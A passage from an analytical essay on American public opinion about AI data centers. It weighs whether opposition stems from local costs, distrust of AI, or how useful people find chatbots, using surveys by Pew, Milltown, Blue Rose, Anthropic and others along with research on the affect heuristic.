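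In Ansolabehere's regression, expected quality of life had the strongest link to support. Axios reports that it was twice as important as electricity prices, while the Salata Institute says it was nearly three times as important as anything else he measured. Prices, pollution, jobs and growth were about equally important. Ansolabehere told Axios he was surprised that jobs and growth mattered as much as prices.

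Neither the 36-point gap nor the smaller one proves that beliefs about bills cause people to support or oppose a data center. People who dislike data centers for another reason, including a dislike of AI, may expect the worst of them in every respect, and the comparison did not include views of AI. The regression can also understate the effect of bills, because comparing people who agree about quality of life hides any effect that higher bills have by making life worse. Only about 80 people expected lower prices, so the level of support among them, and therefore the 36-point gap, could easily be off by ten points.

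Quality of life is also a limited explanation, because a person who says a data center would make the community a worse place to live is close to saying they oppose it. The phrase could cover noise, traffic, a spoiled view or a feeling that outsiders are taking over. The poll is good evidence that worry about bills explains only part of the opposition, but weaker evidence about what explains the rest.

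### How opinion of the effects has changed

Ansolabehere's survey came before most of the fall in support, and people have since become more pessimistic about local effects. *More Americans now say data centers are negative for the environment* (Kennedy, 2026) compares the Pew Research Center's January figures with those from its survey of 10,548 adults in July and August. The table shows the percentage who called data centers mostly bad for each item listed.

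| Mostly bad for | All adults, January | All adults, August | January, only those who had heard of data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39 | 54 | 53 |
| Home energy costs | 38 | 50 | 50 |
| People's quality of life nearby | 30 | 49 | 40 |
| Local jobs | 15 | 24 | 20 |
| Local tax revenue | 12 | 21 | 16 |

The last column comes from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 185* (2026). In January, Pew asked these questions only of the 6,715 people, out of 8,512, who had heard at least a little about data centers. Comparing that column with August would wrongly suggest that opinion on energy costs did not change, so the valid comparison is between the first two columns.

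The last column does help show whether people changed their minds or simply learned what a data center was. If everyone who had never heard of data centers in January had since heard of them and formed the same views as people who already knew of them, the August figures would match the last column. They nearly do for the environment and energy costs, but they are four to nine points higher for quality of life, jobs and tax revenue, so some people must have become more negative. The true share is probably larger than these differences indicate. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026) found that people who had heard only a little were much less negative than those who had heard a lot (42% against 67% on energy costs), and newcomers would presumably be closer to those who had heard only a little.

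The figure for quality of life rose most, by 19 points, which fits Ansolabehere's finding that quality of life is the factor most closely linked to support. The change on jobs may worry developers more, because jobs are the benefit supporters mention most, and in January more people thought data centers were good for local jobs (25%) than bad (15%).

Labow (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*, describes a similar trend in a July poll of 3,424 adults by the AP-NORC polling center and the University of Chicago's energy institute. The share who thought AI would do more to hurt the environment than help it rose from 33% a year earlier to 47%. The share who were extremely or very concerned about its environmental impact rose from 41% to 53%, and among adults under 30 from 38% to 60%. Most were at least somewhat concerned about data centers'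 possible effects on local electricity prices, water supplies and power cuts. Half still thought data centers would be at least somewhat beneficial for jobs and for technological progress.

### What it would take to win people over

If opponents are weighing costs against benefits, a company should be able to change some minds by improving the terms. The University of Virginia researchers tested this in June. Their survey included 2,642 people who opposed a local data center or had no opinion. The researchers asked them how large a one-time tax rebate a tech company would have to give every resident before they would say they supported the project.

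The median answer was $10,000. Paying that to everyone in a county of median size would cost $240 million. About 17% of the sample already supported a local data center, so winning over half of the rest would bring support to nearly 60%. The median rose with income, from $10,000 in households earning less than $75,000 a year to $25,000 in those earning up to $150,000 and $50,000 in those earning more. Of those asked, 22% would accept only more than $1 million, which is hard to distinguish from a refusal.

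These figures show that most opponents do not object on principle, or at least that they will name a price. But the figures are a poor guide to what a company would have to pay. Nobody was offering real money, and people who imagine negotiating with a rich company have reason to start high. People also tend to demand much more to give something up than they would have paid to get it. Even so, the industry might be able to afford the rebate. Amazon has pledged more than $20 billion for data centers in Pennsylvania, about 80 times the cost of the rebate in a median county.

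Companies can also offer things other than cash. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes a later experiment by the same university on which company investments people would prefer. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to four conditions and recorded their opinions before and after. This design is better than asking people for a price because it measures whether their opinions change.

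The bill increases that put supporters off are much smaller than the rebates opponents demand. In POLITICO's January poll of 2,093 adults, reported by Plautz and Marshall, support for a local project halved when it added $10 a month to household bills. At $25, only 39% of the people who had been open to the project still supported it, and 48% opposed it. At $50, opposition reached almost 60%. At $10 a month, the extra charges would take more than 80 years to add up to the median rebate in Virginia's survey. The two polls asked different people different questions five months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that keeping bills down is a far cheaper way to hold support than paying to win it back later. Christopher Borick, a political scientist in Pennsylvania, told Plautz and Marshall that support which falls so quickly is probably not very intense.

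Respondents in the same poll ranked higher electricity prices and blackouts as the main drawbacks of data centers, above noise and environmental damage. They ranked jobs, secure data storage within the United States and growth for tech companies as the main benefits. These January figures are out of date, though, because POLITICO has since found much more opposition.

Many people also want the government to set conditions for data centers. In the AP-NORC poll, most Americans of both parties supported requiring data centers to pay for grid upgrades and use clean energy. Developers could meet both conditions and keep building. But most also supported limiting the number of new data centers, which suggests that some people would oppose new ones under any conditions.

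### Where the local view struggles

Local costs alone do not explain why data centers are less popular than some buildings that are dirtier, louder or more frightening. Americans told Gallup they would rather live near a nuclear plant than a data center, and data centers came last among the ten kinds of development in ITIF's August survey. The National Security Institute's researchers compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. They concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three but use a data center to pass judgment on the AI industry.

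One reply is that a warehouse may bring trucks, but it also employs many people. Another is that data centers are new to most towns, and news coverage has exaggerated how much water they use. A third is that people in the Harvard and MIT poll liked a petrochemical plant even less than a data center.

Political differences are harder to explain by local effects. Neighbors pay the same electricity rates whichever party they vote for, yet in January 44% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans told Pew that data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs. For the environment, the figures were 50% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans. POLITICO also asked about building more data centers across the country, with and without a mention of President Trump. Among people who had backed Kamala Harris in 2024, 49% supported the plain version and 28% supported a push by Trump to develop AI models by building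 data centers. The change in wording wouldn't affect anyone's electricity bill, though the second version added both AI and Trump, so it is impossible to tell which lowered support more.

The people closest to data centers do not always object most. In the POLITICO poll, 53% of those within a mile of an existing data center would support a new one nearby, compared with 31% of those 20 miles away or more. This may be because city dwellers mind another large building less, or because living near a data center is less unpleasant than what people read about it suggests. But in Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, 57% of voters said data centers were hurting home energy bills and 14% said they were helping, according to a Washington Post-Schar School poll reported by The Spokesman-Review. Mark Lauzier, a conservative government worker near Leesburg, told the paper that the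 boom was "diminishing our quality of life".

If many people are reacting to costs they have read about, their opinion of AI may affect which reports they believe. Masley doubts that the backlash is about AI, but he thinks people's views of AI are too mixed to give them much reason to check what they have heard about data centers. In that case, the value of AI, A, would still drop out of the neighbor's sum, but distrust of AI would raise C, the local costs the neighbor expects.

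## The view that people oppose data centers because they distrust AI

A third explanation is that people oppose data centers because they think AI is powerful and expect it to hurt them, for example by taking their jobs. If so, "toy" misdescribes their view. Most opponents would then have a different worry from critics such as McKibben, who complain that AI does too little to justify the electricity it uses.

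### The part of AI a town can refuse

The case for this view starts with how little say people have over AI. A company can release a model to the whole country overnight, and an employer can adopt it without asking the staff. Someone who objects can stop using chatbots, but that won't keep AI out of their workplace or their children's school. But a data center usually needs a local permit, and the officials who grant it have to hear from residents and often need their votes at the next election.

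Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes data centers as a proxy for citizens' feedback on AI and quotes a Vox headline, "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers." *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) quotes Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition. Vila says that people with no data center nearby have begun to object because "what they oppose is AI" and they think stopping data centers is the way to stop it.

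Seb Wride, head of research at the pollster Public First, drew a similar conclusion from its August poll with ITIF, in which support fell when the stated purpose of a data center was training AI models. He said developers had walked into "an otherwise intangible argument about how fast to move on AI", rather than ordinary resistance to a large building.

Writers on the left and right agree with him but blame different things. The left-leaning American Prospect (2026) attributes the collapse in support partly to resentment of AI and the layoffs that came with it. *Data Centers, Polling, November Elections, and the Way Forward*, from the conservative Daily Signal, describes the dispute as a referendum on Big Tech and economic elites. Masley's warning applies to both, since each sees its own political cause in the backlash.

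The neighbor's calculation from the previous section also poses a problem for this view, because refusing one data center won't stop AI from threatening residents' jobs, just as it won't take away their chatbots. Someone who votes no to stop AI must be counting on many other towns to do the same, or must simply want to register an objection. Neither motive is strange, since people vote in national elections for both reasons even though one vote almost never decides the result.

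### The Milltown Partners survey

Milltown Partners' *Behind the Backlash* (2026) investigates who opposes data centers and why. According to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), the firm surveyed 6,872 registered voters from online panels between May 10 and 20. It interviewed extra voters in Texas, Georgia, Michigan, California and North Carolina, where data center projects are under way. The margin of error was three points.

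Voters were split on a data center near their home, with 38% in favor and 34% against. But 49% supported a moratorium on new data centers, and only 16% opposed one. Local harms alone don't easily explain why more people wanted to pause construction than objected to a data center near them, because a person avoids most of those harms if it is built elsewhere. However, a moratorium is temporary, and Axios suggests it could be a way to make companies answer questions about costs and water.

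Milltown found that only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home. Supporters were almost four times as likely to have one in their community, according to *Data Centre Game Plan* (2026), in which the Canadian consultancy StrategyCorp summarizes the research. Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* reports that Milltown concluded attitudes to AI and large technology companies were a stronger indicator of opposition than proximity was.

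The 8% is the share of opponents who are aware of living near a data center, but some accounts, including Bove's, report it as the share who live near one. Many people who live within five miles of a data center don't know it. A more serious problem is that people who oppose a proposed data center do not live beside it yet. Axios cites Pew's finding that 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas but two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas. Many of the people with the most to lose from the next data centers therefore live where there are none today. Milltown's figures are evidence against the idea that most opponents have suffered from living beside a data center, but they do not show that opponents are indifferent to the local harms they expect.

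The reasons voters gave support both views. Voters most often cited rising energy bills (67%), followed by the belief that the gains would go to corporations (59%), water use (57%) and house prices (55%). Fewer cited noise (36%) or appearance (24%). The complaint about corporations fits the distrust view best, but someone can resent who profits from AI without fearing the technology.

Milltown is a public affairs firm that advises leading AI labs, and it advertises the report as a guide to the messages most likely to move opinion. A developer can respond to complaints about noise by installing better fans, but if people object to AI and the companies behind it, the industry needs a national communications campaign, which is the kind of work Milltown sells. That commercial interest is a reason to trust Milltown's percentages more than its interpretation of them.

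### "Rigged for the elite"

Distrust of AI may be part of a wider distrust of the people in charge. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a presentation for the climate coalition America Is All In, draws on several online surveys from December 2025 and January 2026. In one, 6,260 people chose between two descriptions of America, and 64% said it was rigged for the elite and only big corporations and the wealthy could get ahead, while 26% said it was mostly fair to people who worked hard and played by the rules.

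In another survey, 69% of 5,008 people agreed that a handful of private companies should not make the decisions about AI. Blue Rose also found that only 27% trusted tech companies "a lot" or "some" to develop AI to do the right thing. It concludes that a low-trust, populist mood is increasing fears that elites will benefit from AI at everyone else's expense.

Its own figures suggest that this mood explains little of the opposition to data centers. Kamala Harris voters were more than twice as likely as Trump voters to call the country rigged (88% against 41%), but only slightly more likely to oppose building AI data centers near where people live (58% against 50%). If the belief were a major cause of opposition, a 47-point gap in belief should produce more than an eight-point gap in opposition, unless something else was making Trump voters unusually hostile to data centers.

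Americans view some of the companies behind the build-out favorably. Favorable views of Google exceeded unfavorable ones by 58 points, and of Amazon by 56. Opinion was slightly negative on OpenAI (minus 7) and clearly negative on xAI (minus 22). But when Blue Rose asked whom people trusted to protect communities from the harms of data centers, Big Tech companies ranked last of eleven choices, below even oil and gas companies.

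Blue Rose also tested messages for candidates for governor. An attack on "Trump and Big Tech Billionaires" for building data centers raised support for a candidate by 0.6 percentage points, while a promise to keep people in charge of important decisions about healthcare, jobs and legal rights raised it by 1.9 points. Both effects are small, but fear of what AI might do seems to have moved voters more than anger at its owners. There is also little sign on Reddit that anger at companies is the main complaint. Koyama and colleagues grouped only 8% of opposed posts under political and corporate accountability, although posts with provocative political framing attracted the most engagement.

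### Anthropic's Public Record

Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, commissioned a much larger survey called the Public Record. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online between November 1 and December 11, 2025.

Respondents picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's came first (48%), followed by helping people with disabilities (36%). They also rated how much each of 20 possible harms worried them. Job loss was the top worry in every state and worried 64% overall, followed by losing the ability to think for oneself (56%) and misinformation (52%). AI "going rogue" was the least common worry, at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

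These figures don't show that fear outweighs hope, because people could choose only three hopes but could worry about all 20 harms, and Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried" as worried. The order within each list is more informative. People's main hope is that AI will do something very difficult, and their main fear is that it will be good enough to replace workers. Both would require AI to be more than a toy.

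Anthropic also asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable the next day, and the answers make AI look more like a toy. Roughly a fifth of those worried about becoming dependent on AI expected significant disruption, compared with roughly a third of everyone else and about a quarter of the whole sample. In late 2025, most Americans could apparently have lost AI without much trouble in their own lives, and most also feared what it would do to jobs. The same person can believe both, because the first belief is about her own use of AI and the second is about her employer's.

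Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The federal government got 20% and independent experts got 43%. Blue Rose found a higher figure for AI companies, 27%, but it asked whether people trusted them to do the right thing, and people may trust a company's intentions without wanting it to have the final say.

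Anthropic, an AI company with an obvious interest in the results, chose which hopes and fears to list and which results to publish. It followed the findings with its own policy proposals, including mandatory safety testing. Findings that the public wants cures and supports regulation help a company that sells AI and presents itself as careful. The 15% figure does not help Anthropic, so it is more credible than it would be coming from a critic of the company. The sample is so large that national sampling error is only 0.6 points, and the choice of questions matters far more. Anthropic reported nothing about data centers, so its survey shows that distrust is widespread but not that it makes people oppose construction.

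### Expected job losses

The fear of job losses has continued to grow. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) report a Pew survey of 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28. In it, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024, and only 5% expected more. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Konduparty, 53% worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work.

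These fears give people a strong motive to slow AI down. But like general concern about AI, they have grown too slowly to explain on their own why people turned against data centers.

Young adults fit the distrust view better. The share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 56% to 47%. Among Gen Z voters in Wisconsin, approval of data center projects dropped from 39% to 9% in ten months, according to The Daily Signal. But approval among all Wisconsin voters also fell by more than half, so young people's growing worry about AI can explain at most how much further approval fell among Gen Z.

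### The affect heuristic

If distrust of AI is behind complaints about water and bills, a feeling about one thing must be able to change beliefs about another. Psychologists have described one way this can happen, called the affect heuristic, in which people use a feeling that something is good or bad as a mental shortcut for judging it. It is easier to judge a technology's risks and benefits from a general feeling about it than to assess each separately. The more someone likes the technology, the larger its benefits and the smaller its risks seem.

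In *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that people tend to judge high-risk activities low in benefit, and that this is linked to their overall opinion of the activity. This is surprising because society tends to ban things that are both dangerous and useless, so the dangerous things that remain should usually be useful.

But perhaps people weigh the pros and cons carefully, then give their overall verdict whether they are asked about risks or benefits. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments meant to rule this out. In the first, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. About half had around five seconds for each rating. The average correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings was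 −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. People should weigh carefully less often when they have less time, so the stronger correlation among the hurried students suggests that they used a shortcut.

In the second experiment, 213 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each and rated it again. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not mentioned any benefits.

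The texts moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%. The students gave their new ratings right after reading, so the experiment cannot show whether the change would have lasted.

Applied to data centers, the heuristic explains how distrust of AI could make a resident expect more local harm and fewer benefits. A resident who dislikes AI would then view the project less favorably than a neighbor who likes it, even if both had read the same planning documents. The heuristic would also explain why few opponents mention AI, because they would sincerely believe that they object to the water use. However, the experiments show only that feelings about nuclear power affect judgments of nuclear power, whereas this explanation requires feelings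 about AI to affect judgments of a building.

The heuristic also supports the usefulness view. If bad news about a technology's risks can make it seem less beneficial, good news about its benefits can make it seem less risky. A man whose doctor used AI to catch his cancer early might start to doubt what he has heard about data centers and water, without weighing one against the other. Useful AI can therefore also win support by improving how people feel about it. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) offers some support for this. Among both experts and the public, people who saw more risk in AI saw less benefit, and their overall valuation of AI was more strongly linked to perceived benefits than to perceived risks. These are correlations, however, and people who already value AI may simply find more benefits to list.

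### What more capable AI would do to support

Nadella advises making AI do more for people. If opponents fear capable AI, following that advice could increase opposition. For instance, in his example of the doctor's visit, the clerk who used to enter the billing codes learns that a machine can do her job.

Some evidence suggests that people find more capable AI more frightening. When Blue Rose asked what effect AI would have if it became more intelligent than humans, 69% said mostly harmful and 17% said mostly beneficial. When it asked about the future development of AI without that condition, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. (Blue Rose's summary omits the condition and reports the first result as a view of AI's rise in general.) In Anthropic's survey, worry about job loss was nearly ten points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among people who never went beyond high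 school, whose work overlaps less with what AI can do. Even for research and data analysis, where people rated AI most capable, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own jobs.

Other results from the same survey support Nadella's view. The better people thought AI was at a task, the more willing they were to have its help. People who used AI at work every day were also less worried about job loss than people who never used it (54% against 70%). Anthropic suggests that experience may teach people to work with AI, or may show them its limits. Workers who have learned to work with AI may welcome a better model, but those reassured by the current one's mistakes may not. Some daily users were probably enthusiastic about AI before they started using it.

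AI's purpose may matter more to people than its capability. Milltown asked voters which arguments for AI they found most and least convincing. Helping doctors find cancers months earlier was rated most convincing by 46% and least convincing by 7%. For economic growth, the figures were 11% and 24%. AI would have to be powerful to do either, but finding cancers earlier harms few people, while people who expect to lose their jobs have little reason to welcome growth.

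Even so, the message that raised support for data centers most was that they could save families money. It added 11.4 points, more than messages about AI's benefits. Explaining that a data center cooled itself with reclaimed wastewater convinced 64% of voters, while comparing 200 AI prompts to an hour on a PlayStation convinced only 27%, the worst result for any comparison. Masley's comparisons may be accurate but still persuade few people who are worried about the data center itself.

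If people oppose data centers because they distrust AI, rules for AI should reduce the opposition. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* describes a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. With no AI-specific rules, 57% would keep a data center out of their community and 21% would allow it. With safety guardrails, 38% would keep it out and 47% would allow it. The question may have exaggerated the effect, since telling people that something has no rules makes it sound dangerous. But changing the building's power supply has a comparable effect. Blue Rose found that 53% would support a nearby AI data center that ran mainly on wind or solar power, compared with 31% for one that ran on coal or gas, though the AI inside would be the same.

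Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes an October CNBC report on supporters of Trump's MAGA movement. Nearly 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, but only 29% would support a data center within ten miles of their home. So at least a quarter of them wanted AI development to continue but would not support a data center nearby. Distrust of AI is a poor explanation for their reluctance, but it may better explain opposition among Democrats, 80% of whom opposed a nearby data center and only 4% of whom supported one.

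## Whether people find AI useful in their own lives

Nadella and his critics both assume that most people have gained little from AI so far. This is roughly true of the half of American adults who don't use chatbots, few of whom plan to start. Most of the other half say chatbots help them, mainly with practical things such as work and finding information, but the benefit seems small. The best available estimate is that the typical user would give up AI for a month for about $11.

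### Who uses chatbots, and for what

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults between February 17 and 23, 2026. Its report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49% use AI chatbots. About half of those users, or 24% of all adults, use them daily, and 4% of adults use them "almost constantly".

The most common use of chatbots is searching for information, which 42% of adults do. Among people with jobs, 38% use them for tasks at work. A quarter of adults use them for fun, and 24% use them to create or edit images and videos, the kind of use McKibben finds so wasteful. A fifth ask for medical advice, and the same share ask for diet and fitness information. Fewer use them for news (13%), emotional support (10%) or companionship (4%). Practical uses are at least as common as playful ones, though the figures don't show which uses people value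 most, since people could report several.

Chatbot use has grown quickly, but the exact increase is uncertain. Pew found that 33% of adults had used a chatbot in 2024, and its 2026 figure was 16 points higher, but the question had changed. In 2024 Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and it asked only those who had heard at least a little about them. In 2026 it asked whether people ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and lost interest could have said yes to the old question and no to the new one, so the change may hide some of the growth. On the other hand, the old version may have missed a few people who used ChatGPT without knowing the word "chatbot", which would make the growth look larger than it was.

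A survey by Elon University in North Carolina found more users than Pew did. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that in May, 65% of adults had used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. The two surveys have similar figures for ChatGPT, which 43% of Elon's respondents had used in the past week and 44% of Pew's ever use. For Google's Gemini, the figures are 38% and 24%. Google has built Gemini into products that people already had, so Elon's respondents may have counted uses that Pew's did not.

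Some people who don't consider themselves chatbot users still use AI. In Pew's survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they had. Even if every chatbot user is among the 60%, at least 11% of adults read these summaries but don't use a chatbot.

### What users say they gain

Pew also asked whether using chatbots helps or hurts people in five ways. The table gives percentages of all adults, except in the last column, which gives the share of chatbot users who say chatbots help them.

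| Effect on their own | Helps | Hurts | Neither | Helps, among users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 30 | 5 | 14 | 61 |
| Knowledge (how informed they are) | 28 | 5 | 16 | 57 |
| Creativity | 21 | 11 | 17 | 43 |
| Happiness | 8 | 5 | 36 | 16 |
| Relationships | 6 | 7 | 35 | 12 |

Only users can say that chatbots help them, so the last column divides the share of adults who say so by the share who use chatbots. For productivity, that is 30 ÷ 49, or about 61% of users. (Pew rounds its percentages, so the true figure could be from 60% to 63%.) The 61% shows how well chatbots work for the people who use them, while the 30% shows how many adults have this reason to value them.

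Pew's 61% includes people who said chatbots help "a little" as well as those who said "a lot", so the share who find them very useful is smaller. The benefits are also narrow, since most users say chatbots make no difference to their happiness or relationships.

Elon's survey included 1,163 users and found a similar pattern. Among them, 52% said AI had improved their motivation to learn new skills, while 5% said it had worsened it. For written communication, the figures were 49% and 6%, and for creativity 45% and 8%. The margin was narrowest for social skills, at 18% to 9%. Half of users also said AI had played a role in managing a medical condition, 34% in a career change and 29% in a major financial decision. By contrast, DRCF's *Understanding consumer use of generative AI*, research for a group of British regulators, found people more cautious about using these tools when the stakes were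 high, including for financial decisions.

Users also have misgivings. Just over half told Elon they felt lazy or felt they were taking shortcuts at least some of the time. About 39% said they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers instead of thinking for themselves, yet 42% said it had improved their critical thinking. Some users may believe both. Two-thirds check AI's answers against other sources, and half have abandoned a chatbot because it performed poorly.

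All of this is self-reported, and nobody measured people's work. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot may overestimate how much time it saves, particularly if they forget the time they spend checking its answers. But people's beliefs about AI's usefulness matter at least as much to public opinion as its actual effect.

### Why the other half abstain

Pew asked people who don't use chatbots about five possible reasons. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don't people use chatbots?*, report that 60% called lack of interest a major reason, 54% concern about their personal information, and 45% distrust in the accuracy of the answers. Fewer gave not knowing how to use chatbots (29%) or fear of being judged (3%) as a major reason.

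Few non-users expect to start using chatbots soon. In the next 12 months, 5% said they were extremely or very likely to use one, and 16% said somewhat likely. Two-thirds thought it unlikely, including 40% who said "not at all likely". Non-users are 51% of adults, so if everyone who was at least somewhat likely to start did so, the share of adults using chatbots would rise from 49% to about 60%. But such intentions are a weak guide to future use, since many of today's daily users had never heard of a chatbot in early 2022.

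Lack of awareness is also unlikely to be the main reason people don't use AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 96% of adults have heard at least a little about AI, and roughly nine in ten have heard of chatbots. Age matters more, with only 23% of people 65 and older using chatbots, compared with 66% of those under 30. A retired person with no reports to write or exams to pass may have less use for a chatbot.

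"Not interested" could mean that people have no use for AI or that they object to it. Kaye (2026), in *Taking no seriously*, tried to separate the two by asking the same people in two ways. Kaye, who works for the chatbot maker Inflection AI, surveyed about 100 American adults who had not used a chatbot in the past week. When they explained why in their own words, the most common answer by a wide margin was that they had no use for it. One person wrote, "I did not use this last week because I did not need it."

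Kaye then showed them 25 possible reasons and asked them to tick all that applied. They ticked 6.2 on average. The most common choice was environmental impact, ticked by 62%, although barely 7% had raised it themselves. Half ticked data and privacy, which almost nobody had mentioned. Kaye thinks the environment is the most respectable way to express a broad distrust of AI and the companies behind it. The list may simply have reminded people of a worry that had not affected what they did last week. Either way, Pew's figures for privacy and accuracy may be higher than they would have been without a list.

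With so small a sample, Kaye's percentages could easily be off by ten points, but the difference between 62% and 7% is far too large to be due to chance. The result contrasts oddly with Gallup's survey on data centers, in which half of opponents brought up resource use without being given a list of reasons. People think of water and electricity when asked about data centers, but seldom when asked why they don't use chatbots. This suggests that many people do not connect chatbots with data centers, which the usefulness view requires them to do.

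### Good for me, worse for everyone

People who find AI useful do not necessarily think it is good for society. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,545 adults between October 9 and 13. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 50% called AI good for them personally and 49% called it bad, while 42% called it good for society and 57% called it bad. Negative opinions were also stronger, with 15% calling AI extremely bad for them and 3% calling it extremely good.

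Other pollsters have found the same gap. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 50% of voters thought AI was a good thing in day-to-day life, but only 37% thought it was good for society. When Pew asked about the next 20 years, 23% expected AI to have a positive effect on themselves and 16% expected a positive effect on society. Pew's figures are lower partly because people could also answer that the effects would be equally good and bad, or that they weren't sure. Nearly half gave one of those answers about their own lives.

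In the ABC poll, Republicans and Democrats both rated AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on society, so party loyalty cannot explain the gap. Among Republicans, 57% said AI was good for them and 51% said it was good for society. Among Democrats, 55% said it was bad for them and 63% said it was bad for society.

One likely cause is that people judge their own use of AI by experience but everyone else's by what they read and see. They may also trust themselves more than they trust other people. In Elon's survey, five times as many users said AI had improved their own critical thinking as said it had worsened it. But when Elon asked all adults whether people would keep their ability to think critically, 55% were not confident and 15% were confident.

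Still, people can be right to give different answers, because one person's gain may be another's loss. If one of 200 job applicants uses a chatbot to improve her cover letter, she gains an advantage. If all 200 do, the advantage disappears, and the employer learns little about the applicants from their polished letters. Each applicant could truthfully say that the chatbot helped her and that AI had made hiring worse.

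People can also choose how they use AI themselves but not how others use it, and this lack of control is an important part of the distrust view. Finding a chatbot helpful does little to address two common fears in Elon's survey: 69% expected AI to weaken the bonds between people, and 64% thought it would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks.

Most of the 49% who call AI bad for them personally must be thinking of something other than their own chatbot use, such as their job, their privacy or the news they see. In Pew's survey, only 5% of adults said chatbots hurt their productivity, and at most 11% said chatbots hurt them in any one of the five ways. Young people use chatbots the most, yet 37% of adults under 30 expect AI to affect them badly over the next 20 years, compared with 28% of those 50 and older. Pollsters who want to know whether people find AI useful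 often ask whether it is good for them, which is a much broader question.

People are also cautious about the benefits they expect. In the ABC poll, 34% saw a big chance that the growth of AI would make everyday tasks easier. Only 20% saw a big chance that it would make people more productive, and 38% saw little or no chance, according to WOND Radio (2026), which carried the same story. These answers may be consistent with the Pew survey, in which 30% said chatbots already help their own productivity. ABC asked about people in general, and about four in ten respondents fell between a big chance and little or none. Many of them may expect a modest gain, which would fit what chatbot users report about themselves.

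Americans' views of how AI affects their own lives may also be getting worse. In March, a Quinnipiac University poll found that a growing number thought AI did more harm than good in their daily lives, even as more of them used it.

### What people say in interviews

Percentages give little sense of what a benefit is like for the person who gets it. The largest collection of first-hand accounts comes from Anthropic, which invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview during one week in December 2025. Claude conducted the interviews and sorted the answers into categories. *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on 80,508 of these interviews, from 159 countries.

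The interviewees were active Claude users who chose to take part, so they don't represent the public, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears. Of these users, 81% said AI had taken a step toward what they wanted from it, which is roughly what one would expect from satisfied customers. The interviews are better evidence of how AI helps or harms people than of how often it does.

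For some people, AI is clearly more than a toy. An American health care worker who receives 100 to 150 messages a day from doctors and nurses said AI had relieved the pressure of documentation. The worker then had more patience with the nurses and more time to explain things to patients' families, much as Nadella promised at Davos. AI helped a software engineer in Mexico leave work on time to pick up the children from school. A Ukrainian who is mute built a text-to-speech program with Claude and can now talk with friends in almost real time. An American freelancer said Claude had helped find the right diagnosis after nine years of misdiagnoses.

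People in the same interviews also described drawbacks. An American technical support specialist said their company had laid them off to replace their role with AI. A freelance programmer in France worked faster but got no extra rest, and said, "You just have to run faster and faster to stay in place." A lawyer in Israel saved time by having AI review contracts but feared losing the ability to read them unaided.

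Half of the participants mentioned saving time, and 37% had experienced it themselves. A third mentioned learning, nearly all of them from experience. Unreliable answers were the most common concern. More people complained that AI's errors led to bad decisions (37%) than said AI helped them decide well (22%), and most of those who complained had seen the errors firsthand. Most people who said AI's time savings were an illusion also spoke from experience, whereas fears of losing work to AI were mostly about the future. Only 4% raised environmental harm, so Claude users evidently think about AI's energy and water use as rarely as Kaye's non-users do.

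Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) uses the same interviews to study work. Claude rated how much more productive each person seemed to have become, and the average was 5.1 on a scale of one to seven, where five means "substantially more productive", though 42% of participants gave no clear indication. Among those who described a gain in productivity, 48% said AI let them do new kinds of tasks and 40% said it made them faster. Among participants who mentioned who had benefited from AI, 80% of senior workers said they had benefited themselves, compared with 60% of those early in their careers.

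Apart from a small group whom AI had slowed down, people were more likely to fear losing their jobs the more AI had sped up their work. Anthropic's survey of the general public had found that people who used AI daily at work were less worried about job loss than people who never used it. Both findings could be true. Using AI may reassure people at first, but those who see it finish most of their work have reason to worry again.

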